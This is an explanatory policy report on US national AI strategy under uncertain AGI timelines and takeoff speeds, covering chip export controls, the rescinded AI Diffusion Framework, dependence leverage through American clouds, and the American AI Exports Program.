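# National AI strategies that hold up across timeline and takeoff scenarios

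## The strategies and the forecasts they depend on

A national AI strategy is a government's plan for developing artificial intelligence, using it at home, and selling it or withholding it abroad. The United States has more to sell or withhold than any other country. Adam Segal, in *The AI Balance of Power*, counts 40 notable American models in 2024, against 15 Chinese and three European ones. He puts the American share of the world's AI computing clusters, measured by performance, at about 75 per cent in May 2025, with China second at 15 per cent. American officials have to decide how much of this technology to share abroad before anyone knows how powerful AI systems will become, how soon, or how easily China can copy them.

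### Basic terms

Compute means the specialised chips used to build and run AI systems, along with the data centres and power behind them. Developers use it for training and inference. Training builds or improves a model by adjusting its weights, a very large set of numbers, until the model performs well. Inference runs the finished model to answer requests, and a company with millions of customers needs a lot of compute for it. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without its developer, so a thief who copies them gets the whole product. A developer who publishes the weights, making the model "open-weight", cannot recall them afterwards. A frontier model is at or near the highest capability reached at the time.

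A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a stated level, such as automating software engineering. Takeoff is the period between that level and far greater capability, and a fast takeoff lasts months to a few years. People who expect a fast takeoff usually expect recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, and those do the next round of research faster. A government can be right about the timeline and wrong about the takeoff. A rival would have years to respond if AI automated programming in 2028 and then ran into limits, but might have only months if AI automated programming in 2032 and capability then rose rapidly.

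### Frontier-first and adoption-first

A frontier-first government prioritises leading in the most capable AI systems over foreign sales. It reserves the best chips for its own companies and close allies, protects the weights of leading models, and makes it easier to build power plants and data centres at home. In *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (*Foreign Affairs*, January 2026), Jake Sullivan, US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman, who built AI systems in the US government, write that people who put frontier innovation first assume that breakthroughs will compound and that rivals will find them difficult to replicate.

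Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, holds a similar view. In an essay setting out two scenarios for 2028, it argues that America and its allies already have a strong lead and mainly need to avoid wasting it by making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. Its view differs in that it also wants democracies to lead in deployment, and it has a commercial interest in the policy because it sells frontier models. In *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*, Alvin Graylin describes and criticizes a harder version of the view, in which Washington believes it is in a decisive race to artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that does most economically valuable work at least as well as people do. On that belief, the winner gains a permanent strategic advantage, so the only rational course is to accelerate as much as possible at home and deny Beijing as many chips as possible.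 Graylin accepts that the competition is real but thinks this account is incomplete.

An adoption-first government cares more about spreading its country's chips, cloud services and models abroad than about the size of its lead. It sells widely, helps to finance data centres in places where private investors will not, and measures success by how much of the world runs on its systems. The government is assuming that followers can copy a new model quickly, so any lead is short-lived, and that foreign users who have built on the country's systems tend to stay with them.

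Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre argue part of this case in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*. They maintain that reaching the frontier first is not enough to win, and they count at least five separate races with China, including one to shape the global AI ecosystem. But they list innovation first, so their position is still some way from the pure strategy. In an essay published by the Lowy Institute, a writer on Chinese technology challenges the opposing premise more directly. He doubts that superintelligence would bring a "decisive strategic advantage", Nick Bostrom's term for technology sufficient for complete world domination. If it would not, giving up foreign sales to pursue that advantage makes less sense.

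The two strategies lead to different decisions on chip sales to large data centres in the Gulf. An adoption-first official would approve the sale, since the buyer might otherwise turn to China. A frontier-first official would object that it moves computing power out of the United States and might allow a training run that Washington could not control. Sullivan took a position between them in mid-2025, in The Cognitive Revolution's *Jake Sullivan on Navigating AI Uncertainty and Managing Competition with China*. He favoured selling chips to the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia under strict security standards and with a limit on their number, but wanted frontier training runs and most American compute to stay in the United States.

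His position is a hedge, meaning a policy that gives up some gain in the expected scenario to limit loss in the others. The limit costs sales if AI turns out to be an ordinary technology, and the chips that do go abroad carry some risk if it does not. Washington has at least four hedges of this sort to consider:

- keeping frontier compute at home while selling inference abroad
- tying partners to American cloud companies, so that losing access would hurt them
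- keeping the power to withhold the best models
- promoting American open-weight models.

The strategies do not all hedge against the same mistake. Releasing a model's weights openly gives up the most control, and it is easiest to defend when rivals could have copied the model anyway. The ability to withhold a model is most valuable when rivals could not have copied it.

### Eight possible worlds

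Sullivan and Feldman's main contribution is a way to identify which forecast a proposal depends on. They pose three questions, each with two answers.

AI may accelerate to superintelligence, meaning AI that far outpaces humans and can improve itself. Or it may stay "bounded and jagged", with progress hitting limits, at least for a while, and systems that excel at mathematics still struggling with judgement or physical tasks. Catching up may be easy, through espionage, leaked weights, clever training on older hardware, or distillation, which means training a cheaper model on the outputs of a stronger one. It may also be hard, if capability depends on hardware, data, talent and institutional expertise that can't be copied like a file. China may be racing for the frontier, or it may be spending on adoption and waiting to imitate. These three questions combine to give eight worlds. Worlds One,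 Five and Seven all assume a racing China, so comparing them isolates the effect of the other two questions.

In World One, AI reaches superintelligence and catching up is hard, so even a narrow lead could be decisive. In Amanpour and Company's *Fmr. National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan on China, the U.S. & the AI Race* (2026), Sullivan described it as not quite winner-take-all but "winner take a heck of a lot", and said that many people, including heads of major American laboratories, believe this is the world we live in. He and Feldman think Washington might have to consider a new Manhattan Project, with public money, secrecy and perhaps wider use of the 1950 Defense Production Act, which gives the president broad powers over industry. Officials would then have to choose between a single project, which is easier to secure, and several competing laboratories, which might reach superintelligence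 sooner. They would also tighten export controls on every layer of the chip supply chain as far as they could enforce them, and protect data centres against theft and sabotage.

In World One, the two authors also put talks with Beijing at the centre of policy, because faster systems raise the chance of accidents and unintended escalation. They regard a mutual restraint agreement as plausible but fragile, since each government would struggle to verify the other's compliance and could gain by cheating.

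If progress stays bounded and catching up remains hard, the result is World Five, a long innovation race with lower stakes. Research still needs steady support, but not an emergency effort, and the state puts more of its effort into robotics and advanced manufacturing. Foreign sales matter much more than in World One. A model somewhat behind the frontier can still take a large market if it is cheap and well integrated, and buyers get used to what they already have. Export controls are still useful because they slow China, but Sullivan and Feldman warn against controls that hinder American deployment abroad. A government in World Five therefore needs elements of both pure strategies.

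In World Seven, AI is bounded and easy to copy. No country can hold a monopoly for long, and investors may hold back money if they expect others to copy what they fund. The United States would still have to match China's pace of innovation to protect its advantages in cybersecurity, biosecurity and military affairs, but the authors also call diffusion a core pillar of foreign policy in this world. They would give institutions such as the Development Finance Corporation, which invests US government money abroad, a wider remit and more capital to help build data centres and networks. Because secrecy has little benefit here, they suggest that open-sourcing or widely licensing safe versions of key systems may be the better strategy.

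Chip export controls are central to policy in World One but might, in extreme cases, undermine American efforts in World Seven. Publishing weights is a grave security failure in World One and a sensible export policy in World Seven. Two officials may disagree about either measure only because they expect different worlds.

Sullivan and Feldman advise officials to choose the world they think most likely, test each policy against it, and then hedge against the worlds where the country is most exposed, even if those seem improbable. They do not assign probabilities. They concede that policy can change the answers to the three questions, since tighter export controls make catching up harder. The questions also omit timing, and a government whose policy needs five years to take effect would face very different problems if World One arrived in 2027 rather than 2040.

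### How far the forecasts diverge

The forecasters with the shortest timelines shortened them again in April 2026. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, tracks a milestone it calls the automated coder, which is reached when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028 and Eli Lifland's from early 2032 to mid-2030. Much of the change came from measurements by METR, a research nonprofit, of how long a task AI systems can complete on their own. Kokotajlo and Lifland now estimated that this length was doubling about every four months, rather than every five and a half.

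In August Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added a method that a reader can check by hand. "Coding uplift" is the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at the leading companies, and the method assumes that uplift minus one grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median inputs are an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 when the automated coder arrives. The quantity has to grow from 1 to 19:

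log₂(19 ÷ 1) ≈ 4.25 doublings, and 4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

Counted from August 2026, that gives the spring of 2028. The weakest input is today's uplift. A METR study found between 1.04 and 1.2, which METR thought too low because programmers who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Anthropic's staff put it at 4 on average in an April 2026 survey, but they may well be overstating how much their own product helps. With the other inputs unchanged, starting from 4 gives the autumn of 2027, and starting from 1.04 gives the spring of 2030. Brendan Halstead distrusted the confidence of the group's full model and lowered its 70 per cent chance of an automated coder by January 2030 to 60 per cent.

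Then, according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026), four METR researchers who had spent 11 weeks at Anthropic concluded in a study published on 5 November that AI development there was running very roughly twice as fast as in previous years, mostly because of help from AI models. Five days later, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote that they all now expected a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 unless someone deliberately slowed development. They define this as a system that a company would rather rely on alone than on the best human researchers working without AI. That is a more demanding milestone than the automated coder, so the forecast implies an automated coder in 2027 or earlier. In August even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it only a 50 per cent chance of arriving before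 2029.

A jump that large, based on one report, deserves some caution. METR would not have been surprised by a speed-up of 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic redacted the most important evidence as proprietary, so outsiders cannot check it, and METR depends on the company's consent for access. The forecasters published quickly and admit that their modelling may contain errors, though they doubt that any would overturn the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, thinks the jump is in the right direction but too large. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50 per cent.

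Other methods give much later dates. In early 2026, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues reviewed the field for the RAND Corporation in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*. Prediction markets, and models that extrapolate from computing power, placed AGI in the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers they could find, from 2023, had a median date of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task. The median for the full automation of labour, which also requires firms to deploy the machines, was 2116. The survey predates most of the progress that led the AI Futures group to change its forecasts, and the wording of a question can shift such estimates by 10 to 15 years. Different definitions explain only part of the spread. The RAND team found that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different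 conclusions.

Forecasts of takeoff rest on thinner evidence. The August update measured takeoff from the automated coder to an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The forecast had until recently left out the time developers need to retrain models with new methods, and adding it made very fast takeoffs less likely. Halstead also set a minimum takeoff length of six months in a quarter of his simulations, to allow for unforeseen bottlenecks. He considers takeoffs of more than five years quite unlikely once AI also automates hardware research.

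How easily a country can catch up in AI is just as unsettled. The same authors cite an analysis that puts Chinese models about four months behind on a composite of benchmarks. They suspect the true gap is wider, because a four-month gap would imply that China has a model equal to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, and they do not believe it does. Sullivan, however, called easy catch-up "a totally credible scenario", citing what American laboratories say about distillation.

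This is a reason for governments not to build policy around any one date. Mowshowitz calls a plan bad if it assumes more time than 2027 allows, and equally bad if it assumes the crucial events will come in 2027 and has no fallback if they do not. Sarma and colleagues compare AGI to a war over Taiwan, which defence planners prepare for without first agreeing on how likely it is. They propose that officials decide in advance which observations would make them revise a long timeline, such as AI systems completing several-week software projects on their own or substantially automating more than half of AI research.

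## Keeping frontier compute at home and selling inference abroad

Under this hedge, American companies train their best models in the United States, under American law. Foreign customers pay to use those models, or they buy hardware in amounts too small to train a rival. If takeoff is slow, the sales bring in revenue and market share. If takeoff is fast, most of the chips are still in the United States, and other countries cannot copy chips the way they can copy a model.

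*Global Compute and National Security* (Egan 2025), published in July 2025 by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, makes a detailed case for this approach. Egan argues that algorithms and know-how spread quickly, but that a government can control where chips go because they are physical objects from a narrow supply chain. According to Egan, the compute needed to train a model of a given capability halves about every eight months, while the compute used to train notable new models doubles about every five and a half. At these rates, matching a given capability takes just over a third as much compute after a year, while the newest training runs use about four and a half times as much. Followers can therefore reach old capabilities with few chips but need ever more of them to reach the frontier.

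The eight-month figure gives a rough idea of how much time a limit on exports buys. Suppose a partner has an eighth of the compute that an American company used to train its best model:

log₂(8) = 3 halvings, and 3 × 8 months = 24 months

The partner could match that model about two years later with a training run of the same length, if it had learned the more efficient methods. With half the American company's compute, the delay would be only eight months. Distillation or theft would shorten either delay. A two-year delay could be decisive in a fast takeoff, but in a slow one the partner would lose little by waiting if it could buy access to the better model in the meantime.

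The sales also help to keep China out of other countries' AI infrastructure. Egan cites Huawei as a warning, because it had installed 5G equipment in many countries before the US and UK governments recognised the security risk. BT, a leading British operator, expects to spend about $646 million over five years removing it, and Huawei still supplies about 30 per cent of the world's telecommunications equipment. Egan considers AI infrastructure even riskier, because a country that runs its AI on Chinese systems might be unable to detect surveillance or manipulation.

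### Chips, remote inference and data centres abroad

"Exporting AI" can mean selling at least three products, and each leaves the seller with a different amount of control.

| | Chips sold outright | Inference served from American soil | Inference served from American-run data centres abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the chips | The buyer | An American company, in the United States | An American company, on the host country's territory |
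| Who holds the weights | The buyer, for any open-weight or home-grown model it runs | The American company, at home | The American company, with a copy on servers abroad |
| What the seller can stop | Future shipments and support | The customer's access | The customer's access, while the company controls the site |
| How quickly | Over years, as the chips age | Within days or less | Within days or less, unless the host intervenes |

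Chips sold outright are the hardest to take back, because the buyer can keep using them after Washington refuses the next shipment. The buyer can also resell them. Egan cites an estimate that smugglers brought about 140,000 advanced chips into China in 2024. She wants more research on built-in mechanisms that would let exporters verify where their chips are. These would expose smuggling but would not by themselves let anyone turn a chip off.

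A company that serves a model to foreign customers from data centres in the United States can cut them off almost at once. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) describes how Anthropic disabled its two most advanced models worldwide at short notice after a Commerce Department directive in June 2026. Customers never have the weights and can only try to distil the model from its answers. That protection disappears if the company rents out the chips themselves, since customers can then train their own models on them. Anthropic complains that American export law covers the sale of chips but not remote access to them, citing a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their leading models on restricted American chips in South-East Asian data centres. In January 2026 the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed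 the bill.

An American company with a data centre abroad can also lock out a customer quickly, but the host government has physical access to the site. The Carnegie Endowment paper *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) notes that such access makes it easier to steal weights and training methods. Saudi agents took sensitive information from Twitter in 2014 and 2015, although its servers were outside Saudi Arabia. A host that expected a major breakthrough might also seize the site, as Egypt seized the Suez Canal in 1956. Companies could reduce the danger by keeping their newest weights at home and running older models abroad, though local customers would get a weaker service.

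One agreement can combine outright chip sales with exports to American companies operating abroad. Under the partnership that the Trump administration announced with the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, the country would reportedly import 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year. G42, the leading Emirati AI company, would buy 20 per cent of them outright, and the rest would go to American companies building data centres in the Emirates. The total number of chips exported is therefore a poor measure of how many Washington has lost control of.

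### Three proposals for drawing the line

After dozens of interviews with officials, companies and analysts, Winter-Levy sorted American thinking into three strategies: control, diffusion and leverage. Control broadly matches the frontier-first strategy, and diffusion broadly matches the adoption-first strategy. Supporters of control would restrict advanced chips, large clusters and frontier weights to a small club of close allies, leaving out countries such as India and the United Arab Emirates, whose interests only partly match America's. Supporters of leverage would sell on conditions, which might cover only AI security or extend to matters such as military bases and votes at the United Nations.

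A country that keeps frontier compute at home controls the largest training clusters but lets most other AI technology spread abroad. This combination appeals to people who are unsure whether AI will advance in sudden breakthroughs or spread through economies over decades, as electricity did. Another argument for control is safety, because if exports allow three or four countries to join the frontier race, developers will have less time to test each system before releasing it.

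But bargaining over every sale is slow. The Carnegie Endowment paper reports that Microsoft complained repeatedly about the wait for licences to equip its partnership with G42, even after G42 had reportedly divested from Chinese firms. According to Emirati sources, Beijing cited the delay as evidence that the United States was an unreliable partner.

Egan's simpler rule is that the United States should control the most capable compute in the world and help its companies provide "subfrontier" compute everywhere else. She would make an exception for Australia and Britain, which she trusts to host frontier training. The rule is hard to apply because the frontier keeps moving and the largest customers want to be near it. The planned campus in Abu Dhabi would draw five gigawatts, and Egan cites an estimate that a leading training run will need about that much by 2030. She supports the Emirati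 partnership provided safeguards keep the country from overtaking the United States in compute, but she wrote before the governments published those safeguards. A five-gigawatt site is also subfrontier only if American sites grow much larger.

Anthropic's May 2026 essay argues that Washington should try to protect America's lead in AI. In its good scenario for 2028, American models are 12 to 24 months ahead of Chinese ones, compared with at least several months when the essay was written. Washington achieves this by closing the gaps in chip controls, punishing large-scale distillation and promoting exports of American AI. In the bad scenario, Chinese developers stay only a few months behind, and Huawei and Alibaba data centres spread through poorer countries because prices are low and customers can keep the equipment on their own premises. China can spare its older chips for export because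 its own developers use American ones, whether licensed, smuggled or rented abroad.

This last mechanism is the essay's most useful contribution because it connects leaks in the controls on China to American sales in other countries. The essay gives no calculation for its 12-to-24-month figure. Its evidence on compute is easier to check. It cites an analysis of company plans, which projects that Huawei will produce 4 per cent as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2 per cent in 2027. All three policies would also serve Anthropic's commercial interests.

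### The Framework for AI Diffusion

The Biden administration made the fullest attempt at this hedge in its final week in office. On 13 January 2025, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export-control agency, issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*. The rule expanded existing chip controls and, for the first time, restricted exports of model weights. Exporters had until 15 May to comply.

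Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* describes how the AI diffusion rule sorted countries into three tiers. Eighteen close allies kept unrestricted access to chips. China and other countries under US arms embargoes remained effectively banned from buying them. Brookings' *The new AI diffusion export control rule will undermine US AI leadership* (2025) counts about 150 countries in the middle tier, which had limited access with conditions. A Carnegie Endowment (2025) analysis put the cap for each of these countries at roughly 50,000 advanced chips through 2027, with a way to double it.

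American cloud companies could obtain a general authorisation to build abroad without a licence for each project. In return they had to keep at least half of their computing power in the United States, place no more than a quarter outside the top tier, and put no more than 7 per cent in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million chips, for example, would have had to keep at least 500,000 at home and could have placed up to 70,000 in India. As BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) explains, chips belonging to an authorised company did not count against the host country's cap, so one very large American company could have installed more chips in India than India's cap allowed. The rule steered middle-tier countries towards buying services from American-run data centres and away from owning chips.

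BIS also recognised that one company might own a data centre's chips while others owned the building, guarded it or ran its software. It required the chip owner to apply and, if the owner could not vouch for everything itself, to identify the other parties.

The control on weights covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Egan cites an estimate of 6.4 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, which would have put it over the threshold. Open-weight models were exempt, so the rule did not restrict the weights that foreigners could obtain most easily. It also required cloud companies to stop Chinese customers from training frontier models on rented chips. Anthropic was still complaining about this kind of remote access in 2026.

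Winter-Levy had reported a month earlier that one industry source expected national caps to become a "trustometer", a public measure of how much Washington trusted each country. The reactions Egan collected support this. Poland, a NATO ally outside the top tier, called the decision "incomprehensible" and urged the European Union to push back. Israel convened an emergency panel, and India signalled that it would object. The European Commission replied that selling chips to the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Oracle, a cloud provider that stood to lose business, said the rule would mainly benefit Chinese companies such as Alibaba and Huawei.

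On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the rule. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said that the rule would have stifled innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Officials told enforcement staff not to enforce it and promised a replacement. The rule's only observable effect was to anger allies. Because it ended before its caps applied, nobody found out whether they would have kept the largest clusters in America or driven buyers to Chinese suppliers, as Brookings and Oracle predicted.

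The Emirati agreement followed within days. G42's reported share alone would have been 100,000 chips a year, twice the country's basic allocation through 2027. In *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule*, published by the Carnegie Endowment, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2025) had warned against replacing a general framework with a series of bilateral deals. They predicted dozens of negotiations and thousands of licensing decisions, more than the government had the staff to handle. As a result, they expected officials either to give away valuable technology for little in return or to block exports by accident. Egan adds that BIS's licensing work has doubled in a decade, while its staff still use computer systems from the early 2000s.

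### Power shortages, data laws and buyers who want ownership

Electricity is the most serious practical obstacle. New data centres in Virginia wait four to seven years for a grid connection, according to Egan, and recent American reactors took more than ten years to build on average, compared with under seven in China. Serving foreign customers from American soil gives the seller the most control but uses power that domestic training also needs. Serving them from data centres abroad frees that power but puts the model weights within a host government's reach.

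Egan would use Australia and Britain to relieve the shortage. Her model for a remote frontier data centre under American security standards is Pine Gap, a secret facility in the Australian desert that the United States and Australia established by treaty in 1966. Pine Gap is a good precedent for trust, but Britain has high energy costs and slow planning decisions of its own. Much of Australia's potential is in solar and wind power, which would need large batteries to run a training cluster day and night. Neither country would relieve the shortage much if takeoff began in the next year or two.

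Data-residency laws, which require companies to store or process certain data inside the country, can rule out inference served from the United States. A local data centre satisfies these laws, but an American operator may still have to answer to American courts and intelligence agencies. Egan proposes privacy-preserving computing, which would hide a customer's data even from the company running the chips, and sensitive users such as hospitals might accept that arrangement. But a provider that can't read its customers' work would find it harder to notice when one of them was misusing a model.

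Some buyers want to own the infrastructure whatever protections a seller offers. The Dutch parliament has approved motions for a national cloud under Dutch control, and Brazil has set aside $300 million for a high-performance AI computer. Egan argues that useful applications can reduce the demand for national clusters, so she would subsidise access to American systems and support uses such as drug discovery and farming. She also notes that nobody else can yet supply comparable chips at scale.

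Woodward and Rogoyski think most countries can control inference, deployment and data, but cannot train frontier models at the leaders' pace. A government could run open-weight models on its own chips for sensitive work and buy American frontier models for everything else. Washington could sell that government the chips for its sensitive work without giving up the American lead, as long as the quantity stayed modest and the buyer could not combine them to train frontier models.

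### Where the hedge does best and worst

The position does best in World Five, where progress is bounded, catching up is hard and China is racing. Customers pay for American models because they are better, and the revenue helps finance the next ones. Washington can sell widely because a partner with a modest cluster is far from the frontier.

In World One, where superintelligence is close and hard to copy, the domestic half of the policy becomes far more important and the foreign half becomes dangerous, because chips abroad are unavailable for American research and model weights abroad could be stolen. Serving inference from home is much safer. In an emergency, companies could move the chips from foreign customers to research, if chips bought for inference suit the work.

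If AI reaches superintelligence and models are easy to copy, a lead in models will not last. Domestic compute would still matter because it determines how many copies of a system a country can run at once. Exporting large numbers of chips would give that advantage away even if no weights left the United States.

The hedge does worst in World Seven, where AI is bounded and easy to copy. Sytsma's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (2026) explains that once someone has demonstrated a capability, reproducing it tends to become cheaper as hardware and algorithms improve and knowledge spreads. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that efficient algorithms and smuggling have already undermined chips as a permanent chokepoint. In that world, Washington would be refusing sales to protect a lead that was disappearing anyway. The loss would be moderate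 if Washington restricted only the very largest clusters, which few countries can afford. But Egan found that the Framework offended even governments with no plans for large-scale AI, because they saw it as a limit on their sovereignty.

The timeline matters as much as the type of world. If takeoff begins in 2027 or 2028, most of the chips the US exports now will still be running, and Washington would be bound by the terms it has already agreed. If takeoff begins in the 2040s, buyers will have replaced those chips several times, and Washington could have changed the terms with each new order, as long as buyers had no equally good Chinese supplier.

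## Making partners dependent on American clouds

The second hedge is to allow large amounts of American AI hardware to go abroad, provided American companies keep running it. Foreign banks and ministries build their services on American clouds, and the more they build, the harder it would be to leave. This gives Washington dependence leverage, meaning influence over a partner that would suffer if its supplier cut off access.

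Supporters want to create this dependence now, while American products are ahead. Kratsios (2026), who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, claimed in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* that a billion people use the leading American AI platforms, more than three quarters of them outside the United States. Leicht argues in *Making American AI Export Promotion Work* that Washington should strike deals before the market reaches a country, because customers tend to stay with the system they start on. *Export Controls and Export Promotion*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends paying for data centres abroad, training people to use them, and signing trade agreements that encourage reliance on American AI and cloud providers.

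The policy would be useful even if Washington never threatened anyone, because it would keep Huawei out of other countries' public services. If AI progress is slow, the clouds bring in revenue for decades. If takeoff is fast, American staff still operate the servers, and the host government has a strong reason not to help China.

### Where the leverage comes from

Part of the leverage comes from the difficulty of switching. A ministry that changes clouds has to copy its data, rewrite software, test security again and retrain staff. Moving to Huawei chips adds more work, because programmers have written much of the world's AI software with Nvidia's tools and would have to adapt it to run well on Huawei hardware. Changing the model is often easier, because an application that sends text to one model can usually send it to another after modest changes. A country that only rents a chatbot is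 therefore less dependent than one that keeps its tax records on an American cloud.

The operator of a data centre also has technical control. It holds the administrator accounts and can suspend a customer, reduce its share of the chips or refuse it a new model, often within hours. The US government can order American companies to use this control because they are subject to American law wherever their servers are. The host government can issue the opposite order, and the company then has to decide which government it would be worse to defy.

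Export licences cover chips that no American company operates. Exporters need a licence from BIS to ship advanced chips to many countries, and BIS can set conditions on who uses the chips and how the owner secures them. A buyer that breaks the conditions risks losing its next shipment. In November 2026 Commerce widened these licensing requirements for chips in third-party data centres abroad (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*).

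Updates and spare parts give the slowest form of leverage. Suppose a buyer lost 5 per cent of its chips to faults each year and could replace none of them:

0.95⁴ ≈ 0.81

It would still have about 81 per cent of its chips after four years. Falling behind would be a bigger problem than losing chips. At the growth rate Egan cites, the newest training runs use roughly 20 times as much compute after two years. A government trying to compete at the frontier would be affected almost immediately, while one using its chips to translate documents and answer citizens' questions might barely notice.

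A simplified calculation shows when a threat to cut off access should work. Let L be the partner's loss if Washington carries out the threat, p the partner's estimate of the chance that it will, and C the cost of doing what Washington asks. The partner should comply when

p × L > C

L is roughly the monthly loss multiplied by the months needed to find a substitute, plus the cost of moving. If a partner would lose $200 million a month for ten months and spend $1 billion on the move, L is $3 billion. If it sees a one-in-four chance of a cut-off, it should accept demands costing up to $750 million. A tested backup that cuts the delay to two months and the moving cost to $200 million would lower L to $600 million, and Washington could then extract only $150 million. These figures hold only if compliance ends the threat. A partner that expects more demands next year will resist sooner and spend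 more on the backup.

By the same calculation, American leverage is greatest where nobody else can supply anything comparable, and weaker where others can easily catch up. A good Chinese cloud or a capable open-weight model shortens the search for a substitute and lowers the monthly loss.

### Weaponised interdependence

The best-known theory of this kind of power comes from the 2019 article *Weaponized Interdependence* by political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman. They argue that new members of international networks tend to join the hubs that already have the most connections, so a few companies or institutions end up handling most of the traffic. A state can exploit a hub if it has legal or physical authority over the hub and its domestic laws and agencies allow it to use that authority.

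Farrell and Newman describe two ways of doing so. The "chokepoint effect" is the power to deny others access to the hub. The "panopticon effect" is the power to learn what others are doing by watching traffic through the hub. Their main example is SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between banks. After the September 11 attacks, the US Treasury subpoenaed SWIFT records to trace terrorist financing. In 2012, under American and European pressure, SWIFT disconnected Iranian banks, which made it much harder for Iran to receive payment for its exports.

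On the internet, American intelligence agencies could collect data from the large American platforms, but Farrell and Newman argue that the government lacked the domestic institutions to cut countries off from the network. In their account, a government needs such institutions as well as a hub on its own soil to deny others access.

Washington has shown that it can use a chokepoint in cloud AI. When Anthropic withdrew its two best models worldwide in June 2026, it proved that a company could act on a government order almost at once. Customers also learned that they could lose access even if they had done nothing wrong. The episode raised every partner's estimate of p in the calculation above, which made threats more believable and backups a better investment.

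The panopticon effect is less visible. A cloud operator knows who its customers are, how much computing they buy and when they use it. Unless encryption prevents it, the operator can also read what they send to a model. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a warrant or other legal order can obtain data that a provider controls, even if it is stored abroad. Washington could learn from these records that a partner was building up military AI or renting capacity to a Chinese company. Kratsios promised foreign buyers cryptographic protection for sensitive data. That would hide the content of their work, but the operator would still need usage records to bill them.

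The two effects work against each other, because a partner that Washington cuts off moves to systems that American agencies can't watch. If Washington values the information it gets from watching, it has a reason not to cut the partner off.

Cloud AI fits the theory less well than finance does. A bank needs SWIFT because other banks use it, but a ministry can run an open-weight model on its own servers without anyone else's agreement. The hub's position is much stronger in chips, where few companies can supply the best products, so the chokepoint will probably last longer there than in models.

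### The American AI Exports Program

On 23 July 2025, President Trump created a US government programme to spread American AI systems abroad. The White House's *Executive Order 14320* (2025) declares that the United States must lead in frontier AI and ensure that other countries adopt American AI technologies, standards and governance models. The order also aims to reduce international dependence on adversaries' AI, and it gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up the programme (Federal Register, 2025).

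Commerce invited proposals from 1 April to 30 June 2026. Under the rules it published in the Federal Register (2026), companies had to form a consortium led by an American "anchor member" and offer a package with five layers:

- hardware and infrastructure, including chips, servers, networking and cloud services
- data pipelines and labelling systems
- AI models and systems
- security for the models and systems
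- applications for particular uses, such as healthcare or farming.

The consortium did not need a buyer. Commerce wanted a standing menu of packages that American diplomats could offer to foreign governments and companies.

Commerce presumes that a package meets the American-content part of its national interest test if US content makes up at least 51 per cent of the hardware's value. American inputs, assembly and manufacturing services all count as US content. Meeting the threshold does not guarantee selection. Packages that fall short can still be selected, which is useful because factories in Taiwan make most of the world's most advanced chips.

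Ownership rules for models are stricter. Americans must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that holds the rights to the model. A consortium can use a foreign open-weight model if a qualifying American company deploys and supports it, but not if its developer is in a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China. In exceptional cases, Commerce can let a foreign "national champion" supply the models or the largest part of the hardware layer, but only in a package for its own country.

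Commerce planned to check each proposal for completeness within 14 business days and decide within 60 days after that. It received 78 applications, according to its *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, reports that officials said this exceeded expectations, but that former Commerce officials had expected far more.

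On 16 November Commerce named the first 33 consortia, about two months later than its timetable implied for the last applicants. By then the administration was calling AI "super intelligence" and had renamed the scheme the American SI Exports Program. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* counts 19 anchor companies on the published list, several of which lead more than one consortium. The anchors include Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks, Snowflake and Salesforce.

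Winners receive diplomatic help, faster export-control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). They do not receive a contract or a guaranteed export licence. A second round opens on 30 November for companies pursuing a particular foreign deal. These companies need to supply only the layers that the deal requires.

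Salesforce's package shows how dependence can arise. Its software runs on American cloud infrastructure and its AI agents work inside its own platform, though customers can use Salesforce's models or other companies'. A government could change the model and still depend on Salesforce for its records and daily procedures. But the programme doesn't require this arrangement. Applicants have to explain who will build, own and operate the system, and the rules allow the buyer to own and operate it.

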